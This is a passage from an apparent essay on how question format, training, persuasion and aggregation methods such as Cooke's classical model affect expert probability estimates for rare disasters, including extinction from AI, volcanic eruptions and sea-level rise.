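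The odds format probably has some effect of its own. People generally see "1 in 20" as a bigger risk than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone with a fixed sense of how small a danger is would then give a lower probability when answering in odds than in percentages. But this effect seems very unlikely to account for a factor of 750,000, so the examples probably caused most of the difference.

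The public's lower estimate for extinction, 1 in 15 million, is probably too low. If the annual chance of a large asteroid impact is about one in a billion, the chance of one by 2100 is about 1 in 13 million. If such an impact would kill everyone, that risk alone exceeds the public's estimate, even before adding nuclear war, pandemics or AI. This doesn't show that 5% is right, because the true probability could be far above 1 in 15 million and still far below 5%.

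The experiment did not include the tournament's experts or superforecasters, and Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the new question on them. In a comment on the announcement, one of the institute's employees guessed that it would affect them less, because most of the experts already had views on the topics and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. If the new question divided that by 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, their answer would be 1 in 20,000.

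### Listing the causes

An analyst who asks about a disaster also has to decide which causes to name. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, according to which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Two descriptions of the same event can therefore get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, then

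P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. The theory's central claim is that a broad description usually has less support than its parts do when someone lists them separately. "Other causes" brings less to mind than "fire, flood, operator mistakes or anything else", although both cover the same events.

Suppose an engineer judges what is most likely to melt a reactor's core. Equipment failure has a support of 6 and "other causes" has a support of 2, so other causes get a probability of 2/8, or 25%. A colleague replaces "other causes" with fire (1), flood (1), operator mistakes (2) and "anything else" (1). Their support adds up to 5, so together they get 5/11, or 45%, nearly twice what the same causes got before. The catch-all category itself falls from 25% to 1/11, or 9%.

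Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found something similar in 1978 with a fault tree for a car that won't start. When they removed whole branches from the tree, participants should have moved the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved far too little of it. Professional mechanics made the same mistake. An engineer who reviews a reactor's fault tree could likewise fail to notice how much risk is missing if the tree has no branch for fire.

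Doctors also judge a set of possibilities to be more likely when more of them are named. In a 1995 study by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, doctors read about a woman with abdominal pain. One group divided the probability between two named diagnoses and "everything else". Another group saw three more diagnoses on the list. Those three and the remaining catch-all together got more probability than the first group had given to "everything else".

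People may also shift probability for a reason that has nothing to do with forgotten causes. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argued that people start by dividing the probability equally among whatever categories they see, then adjust too little for what they know. Suppose an engineer's considered view is that equipment failure causes 70% of core melts, but the engineer's answer gives that view a weight of only 0.7 and an equal split a weight of 0.3. With two categories, the answer for equipment failure is (0.7 × 70%) + (0.3 × 50%) = 64%. Other lists give other answers:

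| Categories on the list | Equipment failure in total | All other causes in total |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure; other causes | 64% | 36% |
| Equipment failure; fire; flood; operator mistakes; anything else | 55% | 45% |
| Pumps; valves; pipes; power supply; other causes | 73% | 27% |

Whoever writes the list can raise or lower the answer without saying anything false. Fox and Clemen found that the effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject. But it also appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes helping others state probabilities.

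Even the grammar of a question can suggest a number of categories. Someone asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and lean towards a probability of 1/2. If asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday, the same person may think of seven days and lean towards 1/7. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated the 2003 study by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich that reported this effect. The results supported the effect overall, but it depended more on context than expected.

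A slight pull towards an equal split makes little difference to a probability of 40%, but it can swamp a tiny one. Suppose someone's considered view is that a disaster has a one in a million chance, and they give the equal split of a yes/no question a weight of only 1%. Their answer is

(0.01 × 0.5) + (0.99 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 0.5%

which is 5,000 times too high. It isn't clear that people's answers follow this formula at such low probabilities. If they do, the error would be hard to notice, because 0.5% already sounds low.

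Listing the causes of an outcome doesn't always make people judge it more likely. In experiments on the "unlikelihood effect", participants learn the probability of each route to an outcome and then judge the outcome to be less likely. If three routes have chances of 10%, 6% and 4%, for example, the small numbers may make the total of 20% seem smaller. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low answers. Participants in the unlikelihood experiments were given the probabilities, whereas the doctors and mechanics had to supply their own, so the results don't contradict support theory.

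### Time windows

In papers published in 2011 and 2014, Doyle and colleagues studied how scientists and non-scientists interpret eruption forecasts for different periods. According to Donovan and colleagues' summary, estimates for longer periods were biased because people anchored on shorter ones. Many of the observatory volcanologists may have done the same.

The same habit could make short-term estimates too high if people are asked about the long period first. Someone who starts with 40% for ten years might halve it twice and give 10% for one year, about twice what a constant rate implies. An experimenter could test this by asking half the participants about one year first and the other half about ten years first. If the order changes the answers, at least some participants aren't reporting a settled view of how the danger changes with time.

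Another option is to fix the probability and ask for the time. A volcanologist could name the year by which an eruption has a 10% chance of happening, then the years for 50% and 90%. Statisticians call these quantiles. The more usual method is to divide the future into periods, such as the 2030s, the 2040s and later, and ask for the probability of each. The number of periods could then affect the answers, because people may start from an equal split, which is about 17% each for six periods and 33% each for three. Asking for quantiles avoids such a list, though that alone doesn't make the answers more accurate. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes both formats and notes that a significant gap in understanding remains.

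An analyst who needs probabilities for fixed periods may be able to remove part of the pull afterwards. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model like the one in the reactor example, in which an answer mixes a person's evidence with an equal split. Suppose a volcanologist's considered view is that an eruption has a 10% chance within 10 years and a 30% chance within 30. If each yes/no answer gives a weight of 0.2 to an equal split, the volcanologist says

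(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 18% for 10 years

(0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 34% for 30 years

Each answer contains the same 10 percentage points from the equal split, so subtracting one answer from the other removes them. The difference, 16%, is the estimate for an eruption between years 10 and 30. It is lower than the considered 20%, but asking about that period directly would have given 26%. All such differences shrink by a fifth, so the analyst can still tell how many times more likely an eruption is in one period than in another.

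### Natural frequencies

Doctors who interpret a test result have to combine several probabilities, and the format affects whether they combine them correctly. Take the COVID-19 problem that most of the French-speaking doctors and medical students got wrong, where 0.4% of the people tested are infected and the test is positive for 90% of infected people and 1% of uninfected people. With conditional probabilities, which say how likely one thing is given another, the calculation is

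P(infected | positive) = (0.004 × 0.9) / ((0.004 × 0.9) + (0.996 × 0.01)) ≈ 0.265

Natural frequencies turn the same facts into counts from a single group. Of 10,000 people, 36 are infected and test positive, and about 100 test positive without being infected, so the chance that someone who tests positive is infected is 36 out of about 136.

The counts make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. In the first version, the 90% and the 1% describe groups of very different sizes, and the doctor has to remember to adjust for this. In the second, the doctor can add the 36 and the 100. Rewriting the percentages as rates per 1,000 doesn't give this benefit, because a doctor who reads that 900 in 1,000 infected people test positive, and that 10 in 1,000 uninfected people do, still has to account for the base rate separately.

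In a 1998 study, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave practising physicians diagnostic problems of this kind, some as probabilities and some as natural frequencies. The physicians got the right answer several times as often with natural frequencies, although many still made mistakes. The study is stronger evidence than the odds experiment because each problem had a correct answer and the physicians were working in their own field.

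Counts can also change how much weight people give to evidence. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder case in which the defendant's DNA matched a sample from the crime. They took the claim that the match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would match. In a city of a million, for instance, about ten people would match a profile shared by 1 in 100,000. A juror who pictures those ten may reason better than one who hears only "1 in 100,000". But a story can also make an event easy to imagine without giving any information about how often it happens.

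A volcanologist can use natural frequencies to describe warning signs if the observatory has kept records. For example, "Of 50 bursts of small earthquakes, 4 came before a major eruption" reflects both the base rate of eruptions and how well the bursts predict them. For an unprecedented event, there are no records to supply these counts. A researcher could write that AI would destroy humanity in 30 of 1,000 worlds like ours, but that only restates an estimate of 3% in a form that looks like data.

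### Testing a format on known answers

The experimenters could calculate the answers to the physicians' problems. No one can calculate the probability of extinction, but researchers can test different question formats on rare events with known rates and then use the best format to ask about extinction. Karger suggested asking people for the chance that lightning or a falling fridge kills someone. In 2024 he described early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about low probabilities gave more accurate forecasts than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger wasn't sure the results would hold up.

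If a question format improved answers about lightning, that would be encouraging, but it might not improve answers about extinction from AI. Participants judging lightning risk mainly need to distinguish small numbers from very small ones. Someone judging extinction from AI also has to decide which arguments to believe, and a format that makes 1 in 300,000 easier to grasp won't help with that. A format could also do well on the lightning test just because it lowers every answer, which improves accuracy only when the true rate is tiny.

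Researchers can look for signs of poor judgement even when they have no correct answers to check against. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, described two substitutes, consistency and discrimination, which they called silver standards. Consistency means giving similar answers to similar questions, and discrimination means giving different answers to different ones. A person who writes 1% for every catastrophe on a form is consistent but doesn't discriminate. In the follow-up to the odds experiment, respondents who chose the lowest number on the list may also have failed to discriminate, depending on what they wrote for other risks.

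A survey could check both standards by asking each expert about the probability of extinction from AI and of a milder disaster, first as percentages and some weeks later as odds. An expert who answers 3% and 1 in 30 for extinction has given about the same estimate in both formats, though it might still be wrong. If another answers 3% and 1 in 30,000, the survey's users should see both numbers, because their average, about 1.5%, would hide the disagreement.

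## What training and exposure to arguments do to estimates

Training people to estimate probabilities may make their estimates more accurate. It may also change the estimates without improving them, or make people more confident in the same estimates. To tell which has happened, researchers need estimates from before and after the training, an untrained comparison group, and correct answers to score both groups against.

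### Calibration exercises

Calibration training usually starts with quantities that the trainer can look up. A trainer might ask for a range that the trainee is 90% sure contains the length of the Danube. The trainee writes 1,500 to 2,500 kilometres, and the trainer reveals that the river is about 2,850 kilometres long. After ten such questions, about nine of a well-calibrated trainee's ranges should contain the true figure. A well-calibrated trainee would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, and overconfidence is common, so a score that low usually means the ranges are too narrow. The trainees discuss what went wrong, then try again with new questions.

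Ruett, Dalhaus and colleagues (2022) used this kind of training in *Assessing expected utility and profitability to support decision-making for disease control strategies* before asking experts about ornamental heather, which growers spray often to prevent fungal disease. The researchers wanted to know whether growers would do better to inspect their plants more often or to buy sensors that detect stressed plants. They had little data on costs and benefits, so they relied on four heather farmers, two cultivation advisers and an economic consultant.

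All seven experts gave 90% ranges for practice questions, compared them with the correct answers, and explained how they had arrived at them. The researchers also taught them about anchoring and showed them several ways to check a range. One was the "premortem", in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Another was the "equivalent bet", in which the expert chooses between winning a prize if the true value falls inside the range and winning the same prize on a wheel spin that succeeds nine times in ten. Someone who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

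The experts then estimated the inputs to the researchers' model, first individually and then as a group. For instance, they put the initial cost of the sensors between €18,000 and €100,000, and the chance of a high-risk year between 40% and 60%. The training may have led them to give wider or better ranges, but the study wasn't designed to test this. Ruett and colleagues describe the exercises but give no scores from before and after them, and there was no untrained group because all seven experts took part.

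A good score on practice questions can also mislead. A trainee could get exactly nine out of ten by giving nine ranges from zero to a trillion and one that can't possibly be right, so trainers need to check the width of the ranges as well as the number of hits. A trainee who improves without such tricks has become better at recognizing ignorance, but doesn't necessarily know more about rivers or fungi.

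It is also unclear whether the improvement from calibration exercises carries over to the expert's own subject. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, note that someone who is overconfident about the weight of the Earth may not be equally overconfident at work. They also warn that training in probability can't make up for knowledge that doesn't exist. Organizations still use the exercises. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy worked with developers on a calibration game for its staff and the public, according to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*.

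### The Good Judgment Project

Much better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training or to none. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of the first two years, in which forecasters answered 199 questions on world politics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

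The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for comparable past cases, average estimates from several sources, extend trends with care, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. In the first year, another group learned to imagine more possible futures while keeping the total probability of mutually exclusive outcomes to 1 or less.

The following table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Answering 50% to every yes/no question would score 0.50.

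| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The trained forecasters did better than the untrained ones in every period, though nobody did much better than a coin toss in the first week. Working in a team helped more than training did. In the last week of second-year questions, untrained people in teams scored 0.16.

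Training also improved calibration. Both groups were overconfident, but the trained forecasters were less so. Forecasts of 100% were the worst. When forecasters gave one early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, and many failed to revise it as news came in.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment for four years and found that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the untrained group. Trained forecasters did better at both the start and the end of each tournament year. Because the project revised the training from year to year, these results are good evidence that the benefit lasts eight to ten months, but not that a single session would still help after four years.

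It is less clear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which of its principles they had used. They were more accurate when they said they had used comparable past cases, and less accurate when they said they had reviewed an earlier forecast. People tend to review forecasts after getting something wrong, so reviewing probably doesn't make them less accurate. Using past cases may not have improved accuracy either, because forecasters may have cited them mainly on questions where good ones were easy to find.

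Unlike most studies of training, the Good Judgment trials assigned people to training at random and scored their forecasts against real events, so they show that training improved the forecasts rather than just changing them. But the participants were volunteers answering questions on many subjects. The trials didn't test whether 45 minutes of training would help volcanologists judge a volcano they have watched for 20 years.

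### Weather forecasters and rapid feedback

Questions in the tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, so forecasters often waited months to learn how they had done. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's rain finds out within a day and makes a similar forecast the next morning. Mellers and colleagues cite earlier research that found very good calibration among meteorologists forecasting rain, expert bridge players judging their chances of making a contract, and bettors picking winning horses, all of whom had received clear feedback many times.

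Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance on 100 days in a year, and it rains on 25 of them. If 10% had been right, it would have rained on about ten of those days, and almost certainly on fewer than 25. Within a year, the forecaster has learned that rain is more likely on such days than they thought, and can raise their estimate for similar days in the future.

Weather forecasters also have good physical models and long records, which may contribute as much to their calibration as feedback does. The tournament offers some evidence for this. Its forecasters could see their own Brier scores, yet Chang and colleagues found that taking part in an earlier year didn't significantly improve accuracy. This may be because the feedback came slowly and each question was different. People who updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, but they chose to do so and may have been keener or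 better informed to begin with.

### Training in Bayesian reasoning

Bayesian reasoning means revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives, as a doctor does after a positive test. Students can learn it quickly, and researchers can score their work because the problems have correct answers. In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer published a computer tutorial that took less than two hours. Some participants learned to put probabilities into Bayes's formula, while others learned to turn them into natural frequencies, the counts that helped physicians with diagnostic problems. Both methods worked at first, but those who learned to use counts remembered their method better.

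Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, found the same pattern in 113 students, who learned either Bayes's theorem or one of three methods based on counts. All the groups did equally well on new problems straight after the lesson, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems than the others.

In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Buechter and colleagues (2025) compared four courses with no course among 515 students of law or medicine. Every course improved students' reasoning, and the most effective used a diagram called a double tree. For the COVID-19 problem, the diagram would divide people by whether they are infected, then by test result, and then group everyone who tested positive, so a student could see how many of them are infected. In the other courses, students who were better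 at mathematics generally learned more, but the double tree worked equally well regardless of mathematical ability.

These courses teach people how to combine probabilities, but not how to choose the ones they start with. Suppose two researchers learn of a new result that would be three times as likely if AI were going to cause a catastrophe as if it weren't. One started with a 1% probability of catastrophe and should now be at about 3%. The other started at 0.01% and should now be at about 0.03%. Both have applied Bayes's formula correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 100. A course might help them find a mistake in the calculation, but it couldn't help them decide which starting point was better.

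### From middling probabilities to rare ones

The gains in the Good Judgment trials came mostly from questions on which a forecaster could reasonably say 20% or 60%. The same training may not help someone choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

The Brier score would hardly register such an improvement. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a forecaster who says p when the true probability is q can expect to lose an extra (p − q)² because of the error. If q is 1 in 10,000 and the forecaster says 1 in 100, this is

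(0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001

Probability training lowered the scores of people working alone by 0.04 in the first week of the first year's questions, or 0.02 on this scale. A course that completely corrected the hundredfold error would therefore improve scores by only about 1/200 as much. A course could also make forecasters a hundred times too confident about very rare events without noticeably worsening their average score.

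The calibration results also don't distinguish small probabilities from very small ones. Mellers and colleagues sorted forecasts into bins about five percentage points wide, so forecasts of 2% and 0.01% would have gone into the same bin. Practice with 90% ranges doesn't help with very small probabilities either, since it teaches people to give ranges that miss the true value one time in ten. To check that a trainee's estimates are wrong no more than 1 time in 10,000, a trainer would need the trainee to answer about 30,000 questions without a miss.

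Forecasters get less feedback on rarer events. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day takes about 27 years to occur, on average. A trainee who only ever learns that nothing happened may conclude that lower estimates are always better.

Some good habits from the tournament could make this worse. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues write in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the project won by finding faster ways to push probabilities towards 0 for things that didn't happen and towards 1 for things that did. That habit works well when news arrives each week and the answer comes within months. With a rare disaster, a forecaster who pushes the probability towards 0 will nearly always look skilled, whether or not they had a good reason for doing it.

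Trained forecasters can score worse than untrained ones when an unlikely event happens. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of about 15% and 19% would have earned those scores. The trained teams may still have used the better method, since events with a 15% chance do sometimes happen. A single surprise would be even harder to interpret if the forecast had been 1 in 10,000.

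The advice to look for comparable past cases is also least useful where there are none, as with an AI catastrophe.

Researchers could use rare events with known rates to test whether training helps people estimate small probabilities, as Karger suggested doing for question formats. They could train half of a group on examples such as deaths from lightning, then ask everyone about rare events that the training didn't cover. They could measure how many times too high or too low each answer was, instead of waiting for outcomes and calculating Brier scores. An answer of 1 in 100 for a 1 in 10,000 event would then count as a large mistake.

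### The Harvard event

Skill training teaches a method without telling people what answer to give. A talk that argues for a particular answer can also change estimates, and the two might look alike in a before-and-after survey.

On 11 March 2026, Harvard hosted an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously just before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

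Respondents chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or to disempower humanity just as severely and permanently, if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

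People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Said they already knew | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups started with about the same estimates. If newcomers responded as they did because they were hearing the arguments for the first time, which is the obvious explanation, people who already knew a great deal might be expected to have started higher. Perhaps the effect of a talk fades, or newcomers who would spend an evening at this event were already unusually worried. The result for experts rests on two people.

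Confidence rose too, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people had genuinely changed their beliefs. They may have, but a persuasive talk with a hidden mistake could also raise both estimates and confidence.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The study had no control group. If Kestin and Soares had randomly sent half of the audience to a talk by a sceptic or on another subject, they could have separated the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice. The survey's lowest option was "under 5%", so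 it could not detect changes below that level, such as a move from one in a million to 4%.

A control group could have shown that the talk caused the shift, but not that the new estimates were better. If someone moved from 50% to 70%, their Brier score, where lower is better, will fall from 0.25 to 0.09 if the catastrophe happens and rise to 0.49 if it doesn't. The move improves the expected score only if the true probability is above 60%. Calling it an improvement therefore assumes much of what Soares was trying to prove. A sceptic who talked the same person down from 50% to 30% could also claim an improvement by assuming that the true probability is below 40%.

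People who hear a sound argument for the first time should change their estimates, so it would be equally wrong to treat the shift as evidence of manipulation. Someone worried about igniting the atmosphere should have become less worried after reading the 1946 calculation, and later measurements supported that change. There are no such measurements for AI, and months of debate between tournament forecasters haven't settled the matter.

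Researchers could still learn from events like this one by letting everyone hear both a worried speaker and a sceptic, and choosing at random who speaks first. If the order affected people's final estimates, at least part of the shift would have come from the presentation rather than the arguments. Researchers could also ask people who heard the talk and people who didn't to forecast some AI developments over the following year, and later check which group was more accurate.

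## How different fields collect and combine expert judgements

When officials ask several scientists how likely a danger is, they usually get different probabilities, and training the scientists won't necessarily make their estimates agree. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. Some versions test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. Others have the experts compare their reasons before they settle on an answer.

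### Averaging three experts

Suppose three experts give a disaster probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1 + 0.001 + 0.00001) / 3 ≈ 3.4%

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together:

(0.1 × 0.001 × 0.00001)^(1/3) = 0.1%

The median, or middle answer, is also 0.1%. Using the same three experts' answers, an analyst could tell an official that the probability is about 1 in 30 or 1 in 1,000, depending on which average the analyst chose.

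The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. There is then a one in three chance that the right answer is 10%, and this possibility accounts for nearly all of the 3.4%. The lowest answer hardly affects the mean, which would still be 3.4% if the third expert had said zero instead of 1 in 100,000.

The geometric mean works well when experts are all estimating the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because such errors tend to cancel when the answers are multiplied. But a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero. The geometric mean also needs a small correction, because the probabilities it gives for the disaster happening and not happening, 0.1% and 96.5% in this example, don't add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead avoids this problem and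 gives a probability of about 1 in 966.

The median uses the middle expert's estimate and ignores how far away the others are. If the first expert's estimate rose from 10% to 90%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 30% and the median wouldn't change. This limits the influence of an expert with unfounded views, but also of one who has noticed something the others missed.

### Cooke's classical model

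None of these averages takes account of which experts are more reliable. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model to do so. The experts answer test questions from their own field, to which the organizers know or will later learn the answers. For each question they give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They also give three such numbers for each question that officials care about.

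Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, define the two scores that determine an expert's weight. The first is statistical accuracy, which measures calibration. Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected if well calibrated | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% number | 1 | 2 | 5 |
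| Between the 5% and 50% numbers | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% numbers | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Above the 95% number | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Statistical accuracy** | | **0.62** | **0.00014** |

To get the last row, the analyst calculates

2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in each row, and pᵢ is the share that should have. A standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For expert A it is 62%, and for expert B about 1 in 7,000.

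The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving very wide ones. The analyst sets up a background scale a little wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the true value, then calculates

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the scale that the expert's numbers assign to each row. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

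An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and informativeness scores. Halving the width of the range roughly doubled informativeness, a difference that *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls very noticeable. But the accuracy scores in the table differ by a factor of more than 4,000, so accuracy largely determines the weights. Experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined answer scores best. The final answer is a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions.

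This can give a few panel members almost all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine clinicians answered 14 test questions and estimated the chance that various elderly patients would die within 30 days. Two surgeons still in training received 93% of the weight. The weighted estimates ranged from 12% to 51% across the patients, compared with 21% to 63% when everyone counted equally.

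Experts can also come from outside science. Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021) used the method with senior staff from English primary schools, who estimated that precautions against COVID-19 had cut the youngest children's close contacts at school by 53% (*A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*).

### Montserrat and the ice sheets

Volcanologists have used the classical model for many years on Montserrat, a Caribbean island where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995 and later buried the capital. Scientists had to advise on where people could safely live during the eruption. Even when they agreed that part of the lava dome might collapse, they could disagree about how likely that was in the coming months. Combining their weighted answers gave officials a single probability distribution without requiring the scientists to agree.

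The Montserrat case shows that the procedure is practical in a long emergency, but it has contributed little to public tests of the method. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) list the case as a continuing application whose data were not in their public collection.

Bamber, Aspinall and colleagues also used the method to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level. In 2018, twenty-two glaciologists attended one of two identical two-day workshops, in the United States and the UK, and answered 16 test questions. They then estimated changes in snowfall, surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea, for dates up to 2300, under warming of 2°C and 5°C.

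The glaciologists also estimated how much these processes depend on each other. Suppose melting and ice flow each have a 5% chance of exceeding some extreme level. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in 400. If one exceeds its level half the time the other does, the chance is 1 in 40. Rasmussen's reactor team had faced the same problem with backup pumps that could fail together.

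According to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), allowing for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The combined judgements gave at least a 5% chance that the sea will rise more than 2 metres by 2100 under the higher-warming scenario. Two metres is over twice the upper figure published in 2013 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

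The 5% chance of a 2-metre rise applies to 5°C of warming, so a planner shouldn't read it as the overall chance. The weighting also rests on the assumption that glaciologists who judge today's ice well will be better at judging ice that has warmed by several degrees.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Testing experts takes time, so it should produce better answers than weighting them equally. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. In 27 of the 45, they scored higher than both equal weights and the single best expert.

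These results are much less impressive than they look, because the analysts set the weights and scored the answers on the same questions. If ten experts were equally skilled, the method would give most of the weight to the luckiest two, and their combined answer would do well on the questions they had been lucky with. On new questions it would have no advantage, and it might do worse because it relies mostly on two people instead of ten. The comparison also used Cooke's own formula to measure success.

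A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the result on the rest. Eggstaff and two colleagues did this for 62 studies, using every possible split of the test questions. Bamber and colleagues report that performance weights still did better. One of them invented the method, so they are hardly neutral, but splitting the questions answers the main objection to the earlier figures. The split doesn't show whether skill on test questions carries over to a disaster nobody has seen.

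The advantage was smaller when the World Health Organization asked experts which foods cause disease in different regions. In *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 62% of 112 panels. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated, but performance weights gave more informative answers. Only 73 experts completed the questions, and many served on several panels, so the panels were not independent tests.

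Most panels also answer too few test questions to measure an expert's calibration well. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at most once, and so appearing well calibrated. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. If several questions concern the same glacier, one mistaken belief can make an expert get all of them wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

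Weights are most useful when a panel contains some bad judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this on groups of language models. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile once unreliable ones were added. On human panels, reputation is a poor guide to which judges to exclude.

Even a long test would reveal little about how well experts judge very rare events. In Cooke's accuracy score, a true value just above an expert's 95th percentile counts the same as one a thousand times higher. Two experts can therefore receive equal weights and still disagree enormously about the worst cases.

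When experts with equal weight answer in ranges, there is more than one way to average their answers. Suppose one expert expects the sea to rise by 10 to 20 centimetres and another expects 90 to 100. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 50 to 60, which neither expert thinks likely. Averaging their probabilities instead puts half the probability on each range, so the result still shows that they disagree. Bamber and colleagues compared such methods on 33 expert panels. In 18 of them, the first method, averaging percentiles, gave answers so poorly calibrated that a standard 5% significance test would reject them.

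### The Sheffield method

The Sheffield method, also called SHELF, relies on discussion instead of a test. Suppose a panel wants to know how many farms a new plant disease would reach in a year. Each expert first writes down a private estimate with a range. A facilitator turns the estimates into probability curves and shows them to everyone, and the experts explain their differences. One expert's estimate might be much higher than the others because that expert assumed a wet summer.

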